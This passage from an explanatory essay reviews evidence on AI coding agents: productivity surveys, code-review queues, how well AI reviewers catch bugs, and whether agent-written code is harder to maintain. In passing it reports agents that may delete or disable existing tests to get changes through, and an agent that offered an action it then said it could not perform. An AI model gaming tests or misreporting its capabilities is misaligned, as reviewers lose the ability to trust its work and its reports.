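People's own estimates are higher. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR suspects that people take on extra tasks that matter less because AI makes them easier, such as building an interactive dashboard nobody much needed. These tasks add to reviewers' work, because a change of little value can take as long to read as an important one.

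There are good reasons to discount the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed responded, and METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked more closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value.

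The most recent result is more encouraging. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. METR counted only people's own working time, which is the right measure of how much work delegation takes. But everyone used AI, so the trial doesn't show how either model compares with working by hand. The task was also unusually easy to check, because participants could run the program and see how long it took, so the gain could be smaller on other work.

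### Queues at 4,000 software teams

Records from firms' own software can cover thousands of people, compared with dozens in a trial. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of such records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, collected by a platform that Faros AI sells. For each team, the report compares the two quarters when the fewest people used AI with the two when the most did.

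| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Median wait for a first review | +157% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Average time in review | +200% |
| Comments per pull request | +25% |
| Lines changed per pull request | +51% |
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |

None of these measures is the time reviewers spend working on a change. Faros took its review times from work-management tools such as Jira, where a task stays "in review" until its status changes. If a change was in review from Monday to Thursday and a colleague spent thirty minutes reading it, the tool would record days. The typical task now stays in review more than five times as long as before, but that doesn't mean reviewers do five times as much work on it. Faros believes they do work harder, because code arrives before it is ready. It may be right, and changes that are 51% longer surely take longer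 to read, but this can't be confirmed from the status times.

The number of comments is a better indication of effort than the delays, and it increased far less. It also rose more slowly than the size of the changes, so reviewers left fewer comments per line. AI reviewers, which went from handling no pull requests to handling a quarter of them, wrote some of these comments. Faros didn't count rounds of review directly, but it did count how often tasks returned to "in progress" from a later stage. This rose by 14% per developer, while the number of completed tasks rose by 34%, which suggests that each task came back slightly less often than before. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, however, a larger share of changes needed revision. The evidence that changes wait longer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that each one goes through more rounds.

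These teams were not randomly assigned to use more AI. Their high-use quarters will mostly be the later ones, so the comparison also includes whatever else changed at those firms over two years, such as layoffs or a harder project. Faros published only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers don't see the ones that stayed flat. The figures also may not all describe the same teams. Faros reports that monthly incidents, meaning failures in running systems, rose by 58% and that incidents per pull request rose by 243%. For both to be true of the same teams, pull requests would have to fall by more than half, yet developers merged 16% more.

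The data are also weak evidence about agents working alone, which opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests. Most of the changes came from people who had used AI tools, including agents, and then submitted the work themselves. The analysis ended in March 2026, before most of this year's growth in agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Faros also found 31% more merges with no review, so some of the teams were presumably saving hands-on time by skipping review, which is the riskiest way to save it.

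Google's DORA research programme, which surveys people who build software, reached a milder conclusion in 2025. As Faros summarises it, DORA found that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, so good engineering practice offers some protection. Faros disagrees, saying that its records show the same decline at well-run organisations as at others. It argues that developers feel productive long before they notice the queues and failures that follow. METR's first trial shows that developers can misjudge their own speed, but Faros has a commercial reason to prefer records to surveys. Another summary, *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, reports that DORA linked AI use to both higher throughput and greater instability. Faros's records likewise show that teams produce more with AI and have more trouble with what they release.

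### Office workers and "botsitting"

Outside software, few jobs leave a record of every review, so the available figures come from surveys. The most quoted are from Glean, which sells AI tools for searching and using a firm's internal information. Glean reports that workers spend an average of 6.4 hours a week "botsitting", its name for giving AI missing context, checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. The workers say AI saves them about 11 hours a week, but only 13% think their organisation performs significantly better as a result.

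According to Eberly's *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired*, the researchers surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia in December 2025 and January 2026. Glean's research arm, the Work AI Institute, produced the report with academics from several universities. Their involvement is somewhat reassuring, but Glean still has an interest in the finding because it could sell its product as a cure for missing context.

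Botsitting is a much broader category than review. It includes the time spent briefing the AI and repairing its work, both of which the delegation formula counts separately. It also isn't clear whether botsitting has already been subtracted from the 11 hours saved. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* quotes Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the report, as saying that most people don't realise how long they spend working on the tools to get those savings. If they forgot to subtract that time, the real saving is about 4.6 hours a week, and botsitting uses up more than half of the time AI frees.

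Even 4.6 hours may be too high for most workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a March survey that asked people how many more hours they would have needed to finish their week's work without AI. Of those who had used AI at work that week, 25% said less than one hour and 31% said one to two hours. If 56% of users save two hours or less, the others would have to save more than 20 hours each to bring the average up to Glean's 11. Glean surveyed "digital workers", who may well use AI more than the average employee, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Neither survey checked the answers against records of how people spent their time.

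### A larger share of a smaller total

Review can take up a growing share of the work even when agents save time overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that a programmer used to write a change in 60 minutes and a colleague reviewed it in 15, so review made up 20% of the 75 minutes. With an agent, the programmer spends five minutes on instructions and the colleague needs 30 minutes for the review. Review now takes twice as long and makes up 86% of the work, so reviewers may complain, but the total has fallen to 35 minutes.

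The measurements fit that pattern reasonably well, though the evidence on hands-on time is indirect. Maintainers object to more in agents' changes than the tests catch, the changes are larger, and queues are longer. Even so, METR's later trials and Epoch AI's study of contributors to Codex both suggest a saving in programmers' own time. Epoch AI estimated how long the contributors' work would have taken without AI. The share of working days on which a contributor produced at least 12 hours' worth rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI cautions that this doesn't prove AI caused the increase.

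Saving time on each change still may not help the firm deliver more. If one senior engineer has to approve everything and has three hours a day for it, an increase in review time from 15 to 30 minutes per change cuts the number of changes the engineer can review from twelve a day to six. The team then merges half as much as before, even though the programmers have most of their day free. The programmers could use some of that time to share the reviewing if they know the code well enough. Otherwise they will probably start more agents, and the review queue will grow. This would help explain the gap that Chen and Stratton found between code written and work finished.

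## Why reviewers miss mistakes, and whether AI can do the reviewing

An engineer who must approve every change can shorten the queue by reading each one less carefully, but then more mistakes get through. Review quality is the share of errors a review catches (c in the delegation formula). Review effort is the time and attention people put in, which the formula counts in minutes (v). The two often rise together, but a reviewer who doesn't know the code can spend an hour on a change and miss a fault that a colleague would have spotted in two minutes.

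The quality of a code review is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the errors that everyone missed. Researchers can estimate it by planting errors in code or by going back to changes that later turned out to contain a fault. Effort, attention, speed and tone are easier to measure, using records such as comments and timestamps, but an attentive, quick and polite reviewer can still miss a fault.

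### Rare errors and unfamiliar code

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants, where operators monitored machinery that mostly ran itself. Engineers automated the process because a machine could do it better than a person, then asked a person to check that the machine was doing it properly. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log was a common remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

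The half-hour limit doesn't carry over directly to code review, because a reviewer can reread a pull request. But the rarity of errors probably matters there too. Someone who reviews ten changes a day sees two serious errors a day if the agent makes one in 20% of its changes, but only one every two weeks if the rate is 1%. In the second case, the reviewer would naturally start reading faster. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, and its reviewer, now less alert, catches 50% of the errors instead of 80%. The share of changes with an error the reviewer missed then falls from 4% to 2.5%, a much smaller improvement than the fourfold drop in the agent's own error rate.

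Operators also lost the knowledge they needed to step in. Bainbridge noted that people running a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She also noted that a working knowledge of the plant develops only through use and feedback. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Programmers who review agents' code today mostly learned by writing their own, and their successors could lack that experience too. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable since Bainbridge wrote, but that the ironies remained.

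A colleague who writes code usually understands it and can answer a reviewer's questions, whereas an agent's answers may be unreliable. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects, up to November 2025. Conversations that a human reviewer started had 11.8% more comments when an agent had written the code. In one 16-turn conversation, the agent offered to move some of its changes into a separate pull request and then said it couldn't create one.

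### Duplicated code and friendly reviewers

An agent's code usually looks tidy, which may lead reviewers to trust it too readily. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the study most often cited for this, first looked for duplicated logic. Agents sometimes write a new function (a named block of code that does one job) when an existing one already does the same job. The new function uses different names and structure, so a search for matching text won't find the duplicate.

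To catch similar functions even when their code was worded differently, the researchers used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to functions that do similar things. They compared every function that a pull request added with every function already in the project, leaving out those that had only been moved or renamed. Each pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match, so a single near-copy was enough for a high score. The average score was 0.2867 for agents' pull requests and 0.1532 for people's.

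The score measures resemblance, so this doesn't mean that agents wrote nearly twice as many duplicates. Two functions can also resemble each other for good reasons. All 617 pull requests in this comparison came from one project, crewAI, because the analysis needed a lot of computing power. More conventional measures, such as the number of branches in the code, differed little between agents and people.

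Duplicate functions are easy to miss in review because a pull request shows the new function but not the old one. The reviewer has to remember the old one or search for it. If the coffee-machine firm had two functions for fetching email and someone fixed the dropped messages in only one, the other would keep dropping them. GitHub recommends a quick search for an existing version of every new helper function, and warns that agents may copy any duplicate that stays in the code.

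*More Code, Less Reuse* then examined how reviewers wrote about the changes, using 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects. A program labelled each comment as neutral or as one of six emotions. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's changes, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so duplicate code builds up unnoticed.

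GitHub's guide goes further and says that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, which the study didn't measure. Careful and careless reviewers could both write polite comments, whereas an angry comment at least shows that the reviewer noticed something. People may also see no point in being angry with a program. Reviewers who approve a change without commenting may be the least careful of all, but they leave no tone to classify. The study also didn't test whether the changes with the most duplication got the friendliest comments. Its evidence on duplication is therefore stronger than its evidence on carelessness.

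An eye-tracking experiment gives some reason to doubt that reviewers read code less carefully when they think AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, and varied the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. The length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely someone is reading, stayed about the same.

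So the label made people slower and no less thorough, at least while researchers were tracking their eyes. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't count how many of them the participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time improved the review. At work, agents' code often comes without a label, and a reviewer may have dozens of changes waiting.

People can also rely too much on an AI's opinion of the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a language model. The AI's comments drew their attention to particular parts of the code. They found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they did not finish sooner or feel more confident.

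### What AI reviewers catch, miss and invent

Many teams already use AI reviewers. GitHub says its Copilot tool has done more than 60 million reviews, and that an agent takes part in over one in five code reviews on the site. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested how many bugs such tools find. They traced each of 174 known bugs from SWE-bench Verified to the pull request that introduced it, and gave that pull request to AI reviewers.

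The best systems had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini each criticise and revise its own review. Both found about a third of the bugs and nearly half of the most serious ones, though neither model is still among the strongest. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged the tool by its comments would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

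Newer models do much better, at least on security. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models review 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into nine large projects, including the Firefox browser. The models were not told what was wrong. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, and GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three-quarters. The weakest, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, missed, and missed only four that the older model found.

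A review counted as a success only if it explained the cause of the flaw. In 68% of the failures, the model flagged a problem in the right file but described the wrong fault. For example, a nine-line change to the program curl made it use memory after releasing it. All eight models commented on the file, but none diagnosed the fault correctly. Such a comment might still lead an expert to the real flaw, or it might lead someone to fix the wrong thing and leave the flaw in place. Another AI model, Opus 5.5, graded the reviews, although a second model agreed with it on 96.9% of those that contained any findings.

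These percentages don't show whether AI is better or worse than a human reviewer, because the projects had merged every one of these changes, and any person who reviewed them had missed the error. The results could be very different for errors that people do catch. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested AI reviewers on the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Two of the products, OpenCode and Claude, found 3.9% and 3.2% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. In one case, a person had flagged a file for mentioning a folder that didn't exist, but OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure.

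The rate of false alarms varies widely between AI reviewers. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites two company systems with good records. At ByteDance, 75% of an AI reviewer's comments were right. At Ericsson, developers rated 96% of 206 findings correct, and 69% of those important enough to fix. In public projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those people suggested. Adoption was low partly because some of the AI's suggestions were wrong, including 28.7% of a sample of the unadopted ones. In another 24% of that sample, the developer had applied a different fix, so the AI may well have found a real problem.

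### Faster decisions at a low price

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest study of how AI reviewers change code review. It covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects between May 2022 and February 2026. The researchers compared each project before it used AI reviewers, while it used early ones that only commented on the code, and after it brought in agents that can look up other files and run tools.

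Projects that moved quickly to agents cut the time to a decision from 10.4 to 5.9 days per thousand lines of code. Those that adopted AI gradually cut it from 8.5 to 6.0. Those that had relied heavily on the early AI reviewers saw no significant change. Dividing by the number of lines exaggerates any gain if changes are getting longer, and reviews involving agents did tend to cover larger changes. But in the two groups that sped up, reviews that an agent started were also less likely to take more than two days, so some of the gain is probably real.

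The study reports no matching improvement in review quality, which it measures by the absence of six warning signs, such as a very large change or a missing description. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of human-only reviews and in 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI. The difference came mainly from a rule that flags a change if the same reviewer handles at least half of its author's pull requests. An AI that reviews every pull request will always trigger that rule. The result therefore shows that projects rely on fewer reviewers, but it does not measure how many errors those reviewers catch.

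In most reviews that agents started, the agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. In one case that Zhong and colleagues describe, the reviewer couldn't reproduce the bug but thought the change looked "very reasonable", and the project merged it. The reviewer may have read the code carefully, but the comment doesn't show it.

An AI review costs little to run, though the cost depends on the state of the code. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran four review agents and one repair agent on 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 projects, with each of three models. They compared each change's CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to maintain, with the number of tokens the agents used. Tokens are the small chunks of text by which providers charge. Each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. At that rate, a typical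 healthy change, at 9.7, would use about 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one, at 2.8.

Larger pull requests didn't explain the difference, but larger files did. The link with CodeHealth disappeared once the researchers controlled for file size. The agents took more steps to review unhealthy code but didn't make more comments on it. One of the researchers works at CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, though the team publicly registered its main analysis before it finished collecting the data.

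These savings are small compared with the cost of a person's time. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the average review cost between two cents and five dollars, depending on the model. At $100 an hour, fifteen minutes of an engineer's time costs $25. AI review would be worth its price even if it caught only a modest share of errors, unless it created a lot of extra work for people.

### Whether AI review only moves the work

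Sceptics argue that AI reviewers create work for people. An AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, someone has to check its false alarms, and a person is still responsible for the result.

The worry about shared blind spots is reasonable, because the same product often writes the code and reviews it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review, and in 84% of them the same product did both. One product can run several models, so the model that reviewed the code may not be the one that wrote it.

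A team could use a different company's model for the review, but that helps less than one might expect. In the security tests, Grok alone missed 58 of the 265 flaws. Adding GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 cut that to 27, but only three or four would have remained if the models had missed flaws independently. All eight models together still missed 23. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the models share a weakness, those flaws are very hard to find, or the marking was too strict. The code changes reviewed came from the projects' own history, so the test doesn't show whether a model is especially poor at reviewing code it wrote itself.

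AI and human reviewers may overlap less in the mistakes they catch, because they look in different places. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the code behind a paper, and one said a human reviewer wouldn't have opened it.

Running the code checks it without relying on any model's opinion. If an AI reviewer suspects that the coffee-machine firm's workflow loses emails, it can write a test that puts fifty messages in the inbox and counts how many reach the database. If only 49 arrive, the test has confirmed the fault. GitHub advises reviewers to ask for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and to check that the agent hasn't deleted or disabled existing tests to get its change through. A test can still be based on the same mistaken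 assumption as the code, as some of Wu's were.

Computer-checked proofs go further because they can cover every possible input, but they only help if someone can write down the right statement to prove. A programmer could state exactly what it means for every email to reach the database once, but a proof can't show that the urgency ratings are right, because no one can define exactly what makes an email urgent.

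Catching real errors often saves more time than false alarms waste. In the earlier example with a loss of 300 minutes, catching an error early saved 270 minutes. If an alarm takes three minutes to check, checking is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 90 reveals an error that people would otherwise have missed. The systems at ByteDance and Ericsson seem likely to exceed that rate easily.

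A wider search is harder to justify when serious flaws are very rare. Anthropic's security tool raised Opus 5.5's detection rate from 73.8% to 81.5%, but even on changes where the known flaw had been repaired, it reported 6.2 findings on average, compared with 2.2 for the model in its ordinary harness. Checking the four extra findings at three minutes each takes 12 minutes per change. If one change in a hundred contained a serious flaw, the wider search would be worthwhile only if missing one created more than about 260 hours of work. It might be worthwhile for a browser maker, but probably not for a coffee-machine firm. Some of the extra findings may also be real problems, which would strengthen the case for the search.

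The remaining objection to AI review is that someone has to answer for the code and may feel obliged to read all of it anyway. Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made every decision and had to check the computer as well. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that when people do take part, they often steer the agent instead of examining its code independently.

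A person can be responsible for work without checking all of it, as managers often are, and a firm can decide how much to check each kind of change. The table uses the delegation example with a 20% chance of a serious error. A person's review takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of errors. The AI's review takes no one's time and catches 75%, about what the best models achieved on security flaws. The totals leave out false alarms.

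| Who reviews | Total if an escaped error costs 300 minutes | Total if it costs 1,500 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 36.8 minutes | 84.8 minutes |
| AI only | 24.5 minutes | 84.5 minutes |
| Both, and the person catches 80% of what the AI missed | 28.7 minutes | 40.7 minutes |
| Both, and the person catches 50% of what the AI missed | 32.8 minutes | 62.8 minutes |

When errors waste little time, having the AI review the change alone gives the lowest total time. When errors waste a lot of time, having a person review it too can halve the total, but only if the person finds most of what the AI missed. If the person finds only half, delegating takes slightly longer than the 60 minutes needed to do the job by hand. If the AI caught only a third of errors, as in the tests by Pereira and colleagues, relying on it as the sole reviewer for time-consuming errors would bring the total to over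 200 minutes.

Keeping the human reviewer's catch rate high will be difficult. If the AI removes three-quarters of the errors first, only 5% of the changes the person reviews will contain an error, instead of 20%, and the remaining errors will tend to be harder to spot. The AI's comments may also draw the reviewer's attention away from them. One precaution is to have the author fix what the AI finds before the human review, but hide the AI's comments from the reviewer until they have read the code.

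## Whether agent-written code is harder to maintain

After a change passes review, other people and agents build on it. The delegation formula includes that later work only when the change contains a serious error. If agents' code is harder to extend even when it works, every merged change creates more work than the formula includes. Programmers call this extra work technical debt, which arises when a change meets today's need but makes later changes harder.

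### Code debt and inherited failures

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separate two problems that people often call debt. Code debt is found in code that works but is hard to build on, perhaps because its logic is spread over too many files. An inherited failure is a fault that an earlier change left in the code before the next task began.

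The coffee-machine firm could have both code debt and inherited failures. Duplicate functions for fetching email would be code debt even if they all worked, because someone would have to make every change more than once. The dropped emails are an inherited failure for any agent that later builds on the database.

The two problems need different remedies. A firm can reduce code debt by rejecting changes that are verbose or ignore its conventions, as the maintainers in METR's study often did. But tidier code won't fix a fault that loses emails. The firm needs a test that fails when an email goes missing, and someone has to fix the fault before more work depends on it.

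### People extending AI-assisted code

The best experiment with human programmers dates from late 2024, before coding agents were common, so it serves as a baseline. For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Each of the remaining participants then extended one of the resulting programs, assigned at random, without AI.

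The people extending AI-assisted code took about as long as those extending code written without AI, and their finished code was about as good. Neither difference was statistically significant. The original AI users had finished their feature in 30.7% less time at the median, so they seem to have saved time without making the next person's work slower or worse. That saving is less certain than the finding about the people who extended the code, because the participants who used AI in the first phase already preferred to work that way.

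Borg and colleagues passed on only valid solutions, so their experiment tested for code debt and provided little evidence about inherited failures. It also covered only one further task on one application. Many participants didn't finish in a single sitting, and the researchers often had to rely on participants' estimates of how long they had worked. The original developers used assistants rather than agents, so they probably understood their programs better than someone who merges an agent's finished pull request.

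### What happens to agents' code after the merge

Most of the evidence on agent-written code comes from the histories of public projects. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tracked 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. It followed each file for at least six months and sorted the later changes by type.

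| | Files created by agents | Files created by people |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Bug fixes | 181 (11.7%) | 284 (16.8%) |
| New features | 336 (21.8%) | 256 (15.1%) |
| Share of changes made by people | 83% | 93% |

The agents' files received about half as many changes as the other files in the first month, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month on. Over the whole period, the agents' files needed 36% fewer bug fixes.

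The agents' code may have been sound, but Sawada and colleagues also suggest less favorable explanations. Developers may avoid code they find hard to understand. Perhaps nothing important uses the code, so nobody runs into its bugs. People may also have kept the critical files for themselves and given agents the easy ones.

The figures for new features are some evidence that the agents' files weren't neglected. People rarely extend a file that nobody uses, and the agents' files received 80 more feature changes than the human ones. But a few busy files could account for much of that difference, and some of the "new" features may have been things the agent should have included originally. The automatic classifier was also right only about 78% of the time, a high error rate when the shares of bug fixes differ by five percentage points. So the study gives no sign that agent-written code needs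 far more repairs, but it doesn't establish that agents write better code.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later changes replaced or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as people's, but the rate of bug fixing was 45% higher for agents' lines. When agents wrote a larger share of a project's code in one month, the project tended to need more corrective work in the next. Corrective work was greater in projects that often merged changes without review, rising by about 6% for every ten percentage points of unreviewed merges. The link with unreviewed merges is only an association, and a project that skips review probably takes less care in other ways too.

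The agent matters as well. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that within 90 days, projects reverted, or undid, 11.5% of people's merged changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, an agent that works through whole tasks on its own. These differences partly reflect which jobs people gave to each agent. Kraishan identified reverts from commit messages, so the figures leave out any that the messages didn't mention.

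Whether agent-written code appears to change sooner than human code can depend on how researchers measure it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' lines were 17% less likely than people's to change at any given moment when each pull request counted equally. When each line counted equally, a few very large pull requests dominated and the difference was no longer significant. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested 88 combinations of such choices on the same projects. For agents that work under a person's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost no combination showed the code changing sooner than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed this when every line counted as independent evidence. But lines in one project often change together, and only three of the 22 still showed it once the analysis allowed for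 that.

Counting bug fixes is even harder, because someone has to work out why each change was made. In one check, a search for the keyword "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their commits, so agents' code appeared to receive far more preventive maintenance than people's.

Rahman and colleagues found that Xia and Miller's result on bug fixing depended on the method used to sort changes by purpose. Xia and Miller's classifier agreed closely with human labels on 100 commits, so their result may still be right for the projects they studied. But it is too sensitive to the sorting method to support a general claim that agents' code needs 45% more bug fixing.

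The finding that people do most of the upkeep is more secure, because it held under every measure that Rahman and colleagues tried. But all these studies cover code that agents wrote before this autumn's surge in agent pull requests, much of it in the first half of 2025, so agents may well do more of the upkeep now.

### Whole projects after they adopt AI tools

Studies that track only individual files or lines can miss damage to the rest of a project, for example when an agent's new function makes the code around it more complicated. To catch such effects, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 public projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It compared changes in these projects after adoption with changes in 1,380 similar projects over the same months.

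In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Two measures of quality got worse and stayed worse. Warnings from programs that scan code for likely problems rose by 30%, and code complexity, which increases with more branches and loops, rose by 41%. Further modelling suggested that the extra warnings and complexity then slowed the projects down.

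Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agent features were new or not yet switched on by default. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to projects that began merging pull requests from agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. It separately analysed projects that had already used an AI code editor and those with no sign of one.

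| Change after the first agent pull request | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |

A project that adds more code will usually have more warnings and more branches even if the code is no worse. That can't easily explain the right-hand column, where complexity rose by 43% without any increase in output. But complexity in those projects had already begun rising faster than in the comparison group two months before the first agent pull request, so something else must have caused part of the rise, perhaps the AI editor or a difficult new feature. Agarwal and colleagues call these early differences concerning, although they don't see a sustained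 trend. It is credible that agents increase complexity, since He and colleagues also found an increase that remained after they accounted for the pace of development, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reanalysed 509 of the adopting projects and found a smaller loss of quality in those that kept written instructions for AI tools alongside their code. These projects were also much more popular and active, so better engineering habits may explain the difference.

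People choose what agents work on, which weakens all these comparisons. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to avoid this problem by having agents redo fixes that people made before 2021 and measuring both versions with the same tools. They have published the design but no results yet. Even that study will measure warnings and complexity, which matter only if they make later work on the code harder.

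### Agents building on agents' code

Two experiments measured the next task directly by giving agents the same job on different starting code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built theirs, called CodeThread, from 1,377 published benchmark problems. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take a real project and empty out some of its functions, keeping their names and inputs.
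2. An agent rewrites the missing code from a description. The researchers keep its version only if it passes all the project's existing tests and doesn't already solve the benchmark problem.
3. An agent using the same model then tries to solve the benchmark problem twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the original human code.

Both starting points pass the existing tests, so a lower success rate on the agent's version would suggest code debt. Patel and colleagues tested four models on four benchmarks. Success was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, equal in one and higher in three. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for the model GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from professional projects. The average drop across the four models, on the 406 tasks they had in common, was about 5.5 points.

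Each agent made only one attempt from each starting point, and an agent's results can vary between attempts, so a single figure such as 13.1 could be several points off. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to luck. In the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, the successful attempt started from the human code 292 times.

The usual measures of code quality, such as the complexity and length of the first agent's code, didn't predict which attempt would fail. The clearest warning sign was a difference between the agent's code and the human version in how they checked inputs or handled errors. With such a difference, the odds that only the attempt starting from the human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high.

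Suppose the coffee-machine firm's original code stops with an error when an email has no sender, while an agent's version records the sender as blank and continues. If no test includes such an email, both versions pass. The firm then asks for a feature that forwards every email with a missing sender to the manager. A programmer could use the original code's error message to detect these emails, but the agent's version never produces that message.

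Differences of this kind explain only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had another AI model trace 262 of the failures, and it linked 54 (20.6%) to a changed input check or error response. Without those 54, the human code would still have led by 238 cases to 162.

### How one failure leads to another

Pan and colleagues designed their experiment, SWE-Maintain, to also include inherited failures. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes in each sequence from both the developers' code and the code it had itself left after the earlier tasks. Tests hidden from the agent checked the results. The researchers had confirmed that the developers' own changes passed these tests at every step, except where a later change deliberately replaced the behaviour a test checked.

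One sequence comes from python_unidiff, a program that reads lists of the differences between two versions of a file. The agent was Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

1. The first task was to let the program read such a list from a piece of text in memory, where before it had needed an open file. The developers had wrapped the text so that the program could read it exactly like a file. The agent split the text into lines, which removed the invisible characters that mark the end of each line.
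2. The agent's version failed the hidden tests. The agent had no access to them, so it reported nothing and left the fault in place.
3. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text too. Starting from the developers' code, the agent wrapped the text correctly and passed.
4. Starting from its own code, the agent read the line-splitting it had written earlier and copied the method. The new feature failed for the same reason as the old one, and the program now had the fault in two places.

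The agent could clearly do the second task, since it succeeded when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it failed because it took its earlier mistake as a guide to how the program worked. A person new to the project could easily have done the same.

Pan and colleagues made 1,996 such comparisons, using five coding systems and two models. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often from their own earlier code. When success also required passing all the tests from earlier tasks, the rate fell 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. As in CodeThread, each agent had one attempt per starting point, but Pan and colleagues could estimate the effect of luck because both versions of the first task began from identical code. Results on that task differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

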